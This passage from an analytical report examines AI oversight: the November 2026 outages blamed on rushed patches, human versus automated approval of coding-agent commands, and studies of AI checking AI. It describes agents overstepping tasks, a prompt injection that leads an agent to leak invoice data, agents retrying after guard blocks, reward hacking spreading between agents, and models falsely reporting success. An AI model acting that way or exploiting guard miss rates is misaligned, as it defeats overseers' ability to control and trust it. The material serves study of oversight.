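The law could explain why Meta reports doubtful cases, but not why a report would lack details investigators need or why a company would send one without a person checking it. Other large platforms work under the same law, so one useful test would be to compare how often each company's tips lead to an investigation. If Meta's tips led to one much less often, the law could not be the whole reason.

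Such a comparison should also count the children whom police found only because of the extra tips. Suppose a service used to send 1,000 tips a month, of which 200 were useful, and now sends 10,000, of which 400 are useful. Investigators with time to read them all would help twice as many children. If they can read only 1,000 tips and have no way to sort them, they will find about 40 useful ones, down from 200.

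### The November 2026 outages

By the autumn of 2026, AI models were finding flaws in software faster than many organisations could test the fixes. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, a record. The update a year earlier had fixed about 170. According to Forlini, Bank of America had 3,000 employees fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, and hired 1,000 contractors to help them.

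Microsoft delivers many fixes together, so its customers did not have to install eight times as many updates. But each fix changes code that other programs may depend on. Suppose, for illustration, that every fix has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important at a particular company, independently of the others. An update with 170 fixes would then break something 16% of the time, and one with 1,400 fixes would do so 75% of the time. The company would need to test the larger update more thoroughly to keep its old level of risk, but it has less time per fix.

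Between 12 and 17 November, a series of failures disrupted American companies and government agencies. Most of the explanations below come from Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026) and Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026). The one from the National Security Agency (NSA) comes from IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026).

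| Organisation | What happened | Cause it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 450 million users lost access to email for nearly a day | Two software bugs, one of them three months old, combined with heavy traffic and reduced capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | Some customers could not use banking services | An internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks |
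| United Airlines | Pilots lost several apps for 30 minutes | A technology problem |
| NSA | Service on some internal systems deteriorated | A problem during scheduled routine maintenance |
| Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay failed | A technical issue |

The strongest public link to AI came from the office of Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Forlini reports that a spokesperson connected the NSA failure and that week's "banking outages" to botched patches for flaws that AI had found. The statement did not cover the FAA, Microsoft or Apple.

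According to Stanciuc, three people familiar with private talks also told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had given members of Congress the same explanation. The organisations' public accounts are vaguer. Chase cited a bug and the NSA cited maintenance. Either could have involved security patches, but neither organisation mentioned them. In a written statement on 17 November, Warner called the assessment preliminary and named no affected systems or common cause.

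Deutscher reports a broader claim by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who said authorities believed the week's disruptions had occurred because companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before. That explanation is hard to reconcile with an airline control network whose old equipment could not handle a flood of traffic, or with a Microsoft bug that had gone unnoticed for three months. Microsoft's second bug appeared only a day before its outage, so a recent change may have introduced it, but that change was not necessarily a security fix.

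Senator Warner spoke about the outages again on 19 November. He said there was no evidence of an AI-generated attack, blamed AI for a surge in vulnerabilities and called for federal regulation (Thompson, 2026, *Warner on recent tech outages*). No official investigation seems to have published findings on the individual failures by early December.

Some experts doubted that the outages needed a common explanation. Walker reports that the website Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports from the United States in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. Yet the previous 30 days had brought only three major outages, fewer than the typical five. Companies had already been installing record numbers of fixes in October, so if rushed patches were causing major outages everywhere, the monthly figure should have risen too. But with counts this small, a modest rise could easily go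 unnoticed.

Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that the failures had little in common and nothing to do with AI-written code. She described them as cascading failures, in which one small fault overloads the next part of a system. Microsoft's servers were overwhelmed as they tried to recover, much like AWS's management program in October 2025. David Woods, an engineering professor, put more blame on haste, saying that organisations were cutting out tests and cross-checks. Both could be right about the same outage, because a rushed change can introduce a small fault that then spreads through an overloaded system.

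Where patches did cause the trouble, approving them more carefully might not have helped. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems that the patch will affect. More time to review the recommendation would not provide that information. Testing the patch on a copy of the system would, but tests take time and staff, and AI has sped them up less than it has sped up the search for flaws.

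### Disruption now or a breach later

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, defends the rush to patch. Steinhauer agrees that staff don't always have time to test every update and that some fixes break things, but argues that waiting is also dangerous because attackers can exploit known flaws. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse. On this view, the disruption is also temporary, because the number of new flaws should fall once companies have fixed the underlying problems in their software.

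Whether a company should delay a patch to test it depends on how much an outage or a breach would cost. Suppose a week of testing would cut the chance that the patch causes an outage from 2% to 0.2%, and an outage would cost $1 million. Testing would then save $18,000 on average. If a breach would cost $50 million, the company should wait only if the chance of a breach during that week is below 0.036%, or about one in 2,800. Few security teams could be that confident about a server that anyone on the internet can reach.

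If an outage would also cost $50 million, as it might for an organisation that keeps aircraft flying, testing saves an average of $900,000. Waiting then makes sense unless the chance of a breach that week is above 1.8%. Steinhauer's defence is therefore most convincing for exposed systems whose outages cost little, and much weaker for systems that attackers cannot easily reach and that many people depend on.

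We can't tell from news reports how often rushing to install the patches was worthwhile, because reporters cover the outages that patches caused but not the breaches they prevented. A fair test would compare organisations that installed a set of patches immediately with similar ones that waited a week, and count both outages and breaches in each group.

### Untested ideas in science

Scientists describe a similar backlog, although their work doesn't involve stopping a failure or an attack. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude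 that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

A longer list of hypotheses does less harm than a longer list of alerts, since an idea can usually wait. It can even help if scientists can pick out the best ideas. Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas, five of them good, and time to test ten. AI then adds 80 more, four of them good. If the scientists can recognise good ideas, they now test nine good ones instead of five. If they choose at random, the average number of good ideas they test falls from 2.5 to 0.9.

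The survey does not measure how well scientists choose, and it relies on their own impressions of their backlogs. It also lacks a comparison group. Cuts in staff or funding could have delayed experiments over the same period, and the researchers with the most ideas may also be the keenest users of AI. Company-X's recovery times have the same problem. Without similar groups that kept working in the old way, a field report can show that a backlog grew or a delay shrank after AI arrived, but not how much of the change AI caused or what people would have missed without it. A research funder could measure the effect of an AI tool by giving it to a random half of its laboratories a year before the others and counting the hypotheses that each group proposed, tested and confirmed.

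## Experiments comparing human and automated approval of AI actions

Approving an AI agent's commands is one of the few oversight tasks where researchers have tested people and software on the same cases. The results bear on the strongest argument for automation, that the human check was the flawed part of the process and people were already approving dangerous commands.

### Which commands the guard checks

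In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read and search files without a check by the guard model, because these actions change nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, since the user can review and reverse those edits later. Narrow permissions the user has already granted, such as running a code formatter, still apply. Broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, do not, because a program can do almost anything. The guard model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and tasks the agent hands to other agents.

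When the guard blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the session if no user is present. False alarms alone would rarely trigger this fallback, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would issue about 5,000 harmless commands before twenty were wrongly blocked.

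The rule still gives a persistent agent several attempts. Suppose an agent tries three different commands to reach the same harmful result, and the guard has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because a guard that catches one version of a command will often catch the next, and the agent may give up or ask the user. But the concern is realistic, since agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes.

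In Anthropic's March 2026 test, the guard's second pass cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses on the 52 overstepping commands from 6.6% to 17%. Both changes follow from the design, because the second pass checks only flagged commands and can release them but can't block any others. It released about 95% of the harmless commands that the first pass had flagged and about 11% of the harmful ones. Misses also rose on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

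The value of the second pass depends on how disruptive a wrong block is. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, dropping the second pass would add roughly 800 wrong blocks for each extra harmful command stopped. Users interrupted that often might well turn the guard off.

Anthropic collected the 52 overstepping commands from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out harmful commands that nobody noticed, and the guard may do better or worse on those. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher miss rate on ambiguous tasks, where users had mostly not stated the limits that the agents broke.

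### The test with 1,053 people

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, the 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the guard blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The results for individual commands show how much the two checks overlapped:

| | Guard blocked | Guard allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

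Requiring approval from both the guard and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the guard alone, so a tired human reviewer placed behind this guard would have added very little. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the guard blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Their errors were therefore correlated with the guard's, perhaps because the commands that the guard missed also looked more innocent to people.

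Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the guard's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many of them, would produce this pattern. But part of the drop may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who click "approve" without reading get through prompts faster. Fatigue also cannot explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands near the start.

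### Would people protect their own code better?

A developer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully than the testers did. But even if developers refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would stop only 41% of them, less than half of what the guard stopped.

Usage records suggest that people pay attention selectively. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Users probably reject many of those plans over quality rather than safety, but the rejections show that they read some of what they are asked to approve.

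Many users have also stopped relying on prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Of the 290 reports of agents mishandling files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had let the agent act without prompts. Auto mode gives these users a check where they had none, so it is an improvement even with a 17% miss rate.

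Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used clearly dangerous commands, which favours an automated reviewer built to recognise them. It also didn't report how often testers refused harmless requests, so the study compares human and automated reviewers on misses but not on false alarms. The gap of 75 percentage points is too large to result from small design choices, but it applies to obvious dangers and inattentive reviewers.

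Among flagged real sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. An AI model graded the harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant 7 or more, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every level of severity, so the choice of cutoff probably doesn't explain it, but the same pattern would appear if people kept manual approval for riskier projects. Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning the default mode to new users who agree to take part.

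Even if the guard caused the whole difference, faster work could cancel the benefit. The manual rate is about 2.6 times the auto mode rate. If the systems flag the same share of sessions in both modes, auto mode reduces the total number of seriously harmful sessions as long as people run fewer than 2.6 times as many sessions in that mode. Business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, which suggests they are well below that limit. However, these customers also chose the mode themselves, and a company that left ten agents running overnight in auto mode could easily exceed that limit.

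### Why people check less as AI improves

A reviewer may also stop reading because reading rarely turns up an error. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a model by two of the school's researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. In their model, as AI errors become rarer, an employer has to pay more to keep people checking for them.

For example, suppose a reviewer gets a bonus for every correct output, and that reading an output takes effort worth 50 cents and catches any error. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, reading raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by *p*. Reading is therefore worthwhile only if

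*p* × bonus > $0.50

When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a bonus of just over $5 is enough. At 1% the bonus has to exceed $50, and at 0.1%, $500. The employer pays it on nearly every output, because nearly every output is correct. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational manager might delay using a better AI, trust it completely and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

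More elaborate ways of rewarding accuracy do not solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers at work grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The result also applies to pay based on random spot checks, because the AI will have been right about nearly all the sampled cases too.

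Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in the AI's outputs. If 5% of outputs contain one and the reviewer earns $10 for each one caught, reading an output is worth 50 cents on average, however good the AI is, and the bonuses cost the employer about that much per output. The method works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones. When the outputs are live commands, the planted ones also add to the number of prompts.

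In Yin and colleagues' version of the model, the employer can withhold pay but cannot fine anyone. Real reviewers may fear losing their jobs or take pride in their work, so the dollar figures overstate the difficulty. But the same logic applies to people who guard their own property. If reading a command takes ten seconds and one in 1,000 is harmful, reading them all saves time only if the damage from a harmful command would take the user more than 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to repair. A deleted database would take far longer than that and a deleted scratch file far less, but users can't tell which they face until they read the command.

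### Prompts with better information

People sometimes approve harmful actions because the approval prompt doesn't show them what is wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so even an attentive person has no reason to refuse.

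Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt, 20 people to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
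| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better prompts more than halved the harmful approvals, mostly by adding facts. Arranging the facts better also seemed to help, but the experiment had too few people to rule out no effect.

For someone who handles 100 prompts a day, the extra reading in the best version would raise the daily total from 27 minutes to about 55. The sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so the study cannot show whether people would still read the longer prompts after a week.

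A clearer display can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to try a new display of an agent's work. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the researchers' studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Anthropic avoids this problem in Claude Code's guard by giving the guard the agent's commands without the agent's explanations. The guard did worse when Anthropic left in the explanations and the results of commands.

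People in these experiments caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. Even with the shortest prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests. This fits Bastani and Cachon's model, since half of the requests were harmful and careful reading was often useful. But the volunteers also had no coding task to distract them, so the difference cannot be attributed to the frequency of harm alone.

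### When AI chooses what people review

Another way to help reviewers is to send them fewer requests. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

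People who approved all 18 actions themselves blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. In a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the user. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten evidently did not make people noticeably more careful.

People made the final decision on all seven actions in both groups, so these figures do not compare human judgement with the model's. The model had flagged all seven. If it had blocked every action it passed to people, no overreach would have occurred, but it would also have stopped three actions that the task required.

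A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for broad categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. People in all three groups nevertheless reported feeling highly in control.

Not every approval was a mistake. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but possibly welcome. The strongest reason to keep asking users is that they are entitled to change their minds about what they want, and a guard can only guess. When the branches were deleted, the user knew whether "old branches" included the ones on the shared server. A prompt listing those branches for approval would have used that knowledge, but one showing only the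 delete command might not have.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested more generally which decisions to leave to people. Participants in an online experiment judged whether statements were true, often with an AI estimate shown. When the AI was confident, people made less effort to check for themselves. They also gave its estimate too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. As a result, they were right less often than if they had followed the AI.

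The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. This worked better than either people or the AI alone. Showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases barely improved the results. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best division of labour would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

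In other settings people trust AI too much. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. A designer therefore cannot assume which way reviewers will err.

Approving commands also differs from checking facts in ways that make full automation riskier. Agarwal and colleagues counted both kinds of error equally, but wrongly allowing a deletion can do far more harm than wrongly delaying one. Their method assumes that the AI's confidence is accurate, so that statements it rates 95% likely are true 95% of the time. A developer can verify this for ordinary statements with a large set of known answers, but dangerous commands are rare, so it takes a long time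 to collect enough of them for the same test.

### Green's case against relying on a human check

Laws often require a person to review an algorithm's decisions, on the assumption that the person will catch its mistakes. Green (2022) examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and argued that the assumption is usually false. Some of the systems these policies cover use AI, such as face recognition, while others calculate simpler risk scores.

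Police in London believed that a face recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States disagreed with risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release. One exception is a study Green cites, in which child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's errors.

Green's second objection is that a weak human check can be worse than none. It reassures the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on the employee who approved the decision rather than the managers who bought the system. In Yan's study, participants felt in control while approving most of the overreach they were asked about, which shows how easily such reassurance can arise.

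Anthropic's results support Green's first objection, but Green does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone. Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any human oversight it relies on works, and to obtain public approval. Green would have the agency improve or abandon an algorithm that is too unreliable to use without frequent corrections.

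An agency could gather some of that evidence by planting known errors among the cases its staff review and publishing the share the staff catch. If it wanted to replace the staff with an automated guard, it could run the guard on the same cases and publish the share it catches, along with how many correct decisions the staff and the guard each rejected.

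## AI systems checking other AI systems: arguments and experiments

Planting known errors works only when somebody knows the right answers, and there is no answer key for whether a new AI model is safe to release. Developers study the model in many indirect ways and then judge the combined results. They have begun to give parts of this research to AI agents, so some of the evidence now comes from other AI systems.

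In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argue that this could lead to safety assessments that look convincing but are badly wrong. They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, and are concerned about errors that nobody notices.

### From flawed judgement to false assurance

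Under one plan, AI systems help check their successors, one model generation at a time. People first establish that an existing agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Copies of that agent then help study its successor and estimate how likely it is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers put the successor to work, partly to help assess the next model. One wrong assessment can therefore make all the later ones unreliable.

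The argument has five premises:

1. A safety assessment rests on tasks where success has no clear definition and human judgement is systematically flawed.
2. Training on that judgement leaves agents with the kinds of error that reviewers miss.
3. Agents produce research faster than people can review it, and they will eventually design the metrics that later research tries to improve.
4. The resulting studies share weaknesses, so together they provide less evidence than their number suggests.
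5. People may not discover the mistake until a dangerous model is already in use.

Many research tasks don't fit the first premise. Anyone with the right training can check a proof, and people agree on whether a photograph shows a bus even if they would struggle to define one. Working out what an honesty test implies about a model's behaviour after release is much harder, because nobody can safely give the model a chance to do serious harm. Researchers rely instead on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, measurements of activity inside the model and experiments on weaker models. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than usual. When evidence is this indirect, experts can share a wrong belief for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light.

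A risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 had a similar problem. Its section on AI that automates research relied partly on a survey about how people used Anthropic's model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section as first received and then again with expected changes. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. This criticism of the argument doesn't show that the model was dangerous. The case also counts slightly against Bowkis and colleagues, since an outside reviewer caught the weakness.

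The second premise needs more support than it seems to. Suppose an agent's first hundred papers contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers notice 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes each kind of error as often as reviewers notice it, the next hundred papers contain nine errors of each kind. The share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 82% to 50%, but the number they miss also falls, from 18 to nine, so the research has improved.

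Training can make the research worse only by creating new errors. That could happen if an agent learns that a confident summary wins approval whether or not the experiment supports it. Current models sometimes misrepresent their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

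The third premise is partly about reviewers running out of time, as in the queueing models, but its point about metrics is newer. People still choose most of the scores that research agents try to improve. If an agent designed an honesty score that accidentally rewarded vague answers, a hundred later studies could each find a better way to make models vague and report it as progress on honesty.

How much the fifth premise matters depends on how capable the models are. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, which might make a wrong assessment easy to discover today. They expect this to change as models surpass people. They did not measure how many errors reviewers miss in AI research and in human research, so their claim that reviewers will miss more in AI research is still a prediction.

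### Ten studies that fail together

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with ten papers, each giving evidence that a new agent is not scheming. All ten rest on the same theory of how AI models behave, so people could place far too much confidence in the conclusion even if each paper is sound on its own terms.

Some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose each study has a 20% chance of misleading, meaning that it would clear an agent that is in fact scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is

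0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. Now suppose they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that all ten mislead if it is. Each study can still have a 20% chance of misleading overall, but all ten now mislead together about 5% of the time, roughly 500,000 times as often.

Suppose the developers initially put the chance that the agent was scheming at 10%, and suppose the studies would always clear a harmless agent. If the developers treat ten clean results as independent, their estimate should fall to about one in 90 million. If they account for the shared assumption, it should fall only to about one in 180.

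Comparing the studies in pairs would give little warning that they could all mislead together. Any two of them mislead together 7.4% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent, which looks like a minor overlap. Adding ninety more studies built on the same assumption would leave the chance that every study misleads at 5%. Adding a single study that didn't depend on that assumption, with the same 20% error rate, would cut that chance to 1%.

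Human researchers share assumptions too, as the physicists did. AI agents can have even more in common, because they may be copies of one model with the same training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing engineering methods that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. Asking an agent to pick the ten most important papers would be easier, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of what matters.

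In one well-known proposal for supervising AI on hard questions, two AI systems debate so that a person needs to judge only one disputed step. This works best when the steps form a logical chain. Bowkis and colleagues object that a safety assessment instead combines many uncertain estimates, and that existing versions of debate include no method for combining estimates with correlated errors.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

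An obvious precaution is to have a different AI model review the work. To measure how different models are, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the models had chosen the same wrong answer.

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
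| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Helm questions, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies. Switching to another company's model would therefore have added little independence. More accurate models also agreed more often. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong option can be much more tempting than the others or the answer key can be wrong.

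Kim and colleagues' measure starts from questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out how often that happens. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that includes it. They compare how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

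Independent models score 0 for similarity and identical ones score 1. The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. Two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of questions and both be wrong on 1%. Two models with the same accuracy that agree on 91% have a similarity of 0.5 and are both wrong on 5.5%. A reviewer that similar would share 55% of the other model's mistakes, compared with 10% for an independent reviewer.

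Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Good models resemble one another and also deserve high scores, which could explain much of that correlation. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

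Across 130 models, similarity rose with ability, even between models from different developers. If that trend continues, AI reviewers will become less independent as people rely on them more. But both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and both measured similarity mainly on questions with fixed answers. Goel and colleagues' judges also had to grade from their own knowledge. A reviewer that can run the code or inspect the raw data has other ways to find a mistake, even one it would have made itself.

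Nor are people fully independent of AI reviewers. Anthropic's testers did worse on the commands that its guard model had also missed.

### Training against a flawed score

A mistake that two models happen to share may never matter, but it matters much more when training searches for answers that a flawed check will approve, because the search tends to find the check's mistakes.

The best-studied case is the reward model, a program that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. Developers use its scores to train language models because asking a person about every answer would take far too long. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when this training goes too far. They used one fixed reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. This let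 them compare the score a language model was trained to raise with the score the fixed model gave it.

At first both scores rose. After a certain point the learned score kept improving while the true one stalled or fell. The true improvement roughly followed the curve

improvement = *d* (α − β log *d*)

where *d* measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. (Strictly, *d* is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence.) On this curve, the improvement is greatest at a certain distance and has vanished completely at about 2.7 times that distance. A developer who watched only the learned score would see steady progress throughout.

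Some newer training methods learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fitted these methods. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

More human comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, showed that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

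√ min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the amount of optimisation, measured by the KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further training brings no reliable benefit and risks doing harm. If a developer goes from 10,000 comparisons to a million, log *M* rises by half. The developer can then safely optimise about 50% more and expect about 22% more improvement, in return for 100 times as much data. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, although another AI model made those comparisons and people may be less consistent.

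These results support the second premise of Bowkis and colleagues' argument in a setting where researchers could measure the true score. They also suggest stopping early as a remedy. That is harder in safety research, because nobody has the true score that would show when to stop.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also come to share errors by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions were not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if the agent could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

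In Vaid's experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of their teammates' code, and software labelled code in the record as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Teams cheated even in the first round, before they had anything to copy, at a rate of 33%. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

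In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it then cheated. Although it was labeled as code not to copy, it still showed them how to cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

An honest agent's warning about a cheat was much less effective if the software had already accepted the cheat. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents still cheated after the warning. When the software had already accepted it, 82% did. The software's fast, careless check had largely cancelled out the agent's slower, better one. Reversing the acceptance after an audit cut the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%.

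Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. There were no labels. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but where they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. When the agents in these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules.

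After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each task therefore seems to be a simple precaution.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Results for other models varied widely. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's went up less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks also made cheating unusually tempting, since honest work could not pass. The exact rates would probably not carry over to ordinary projects.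 The finding about the label's effect is more reliable, because Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only the label.

### Automated researchers that succeeded

The best evidence on the other side is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each one for about half an hour on a single processor, shared the results and tried again.

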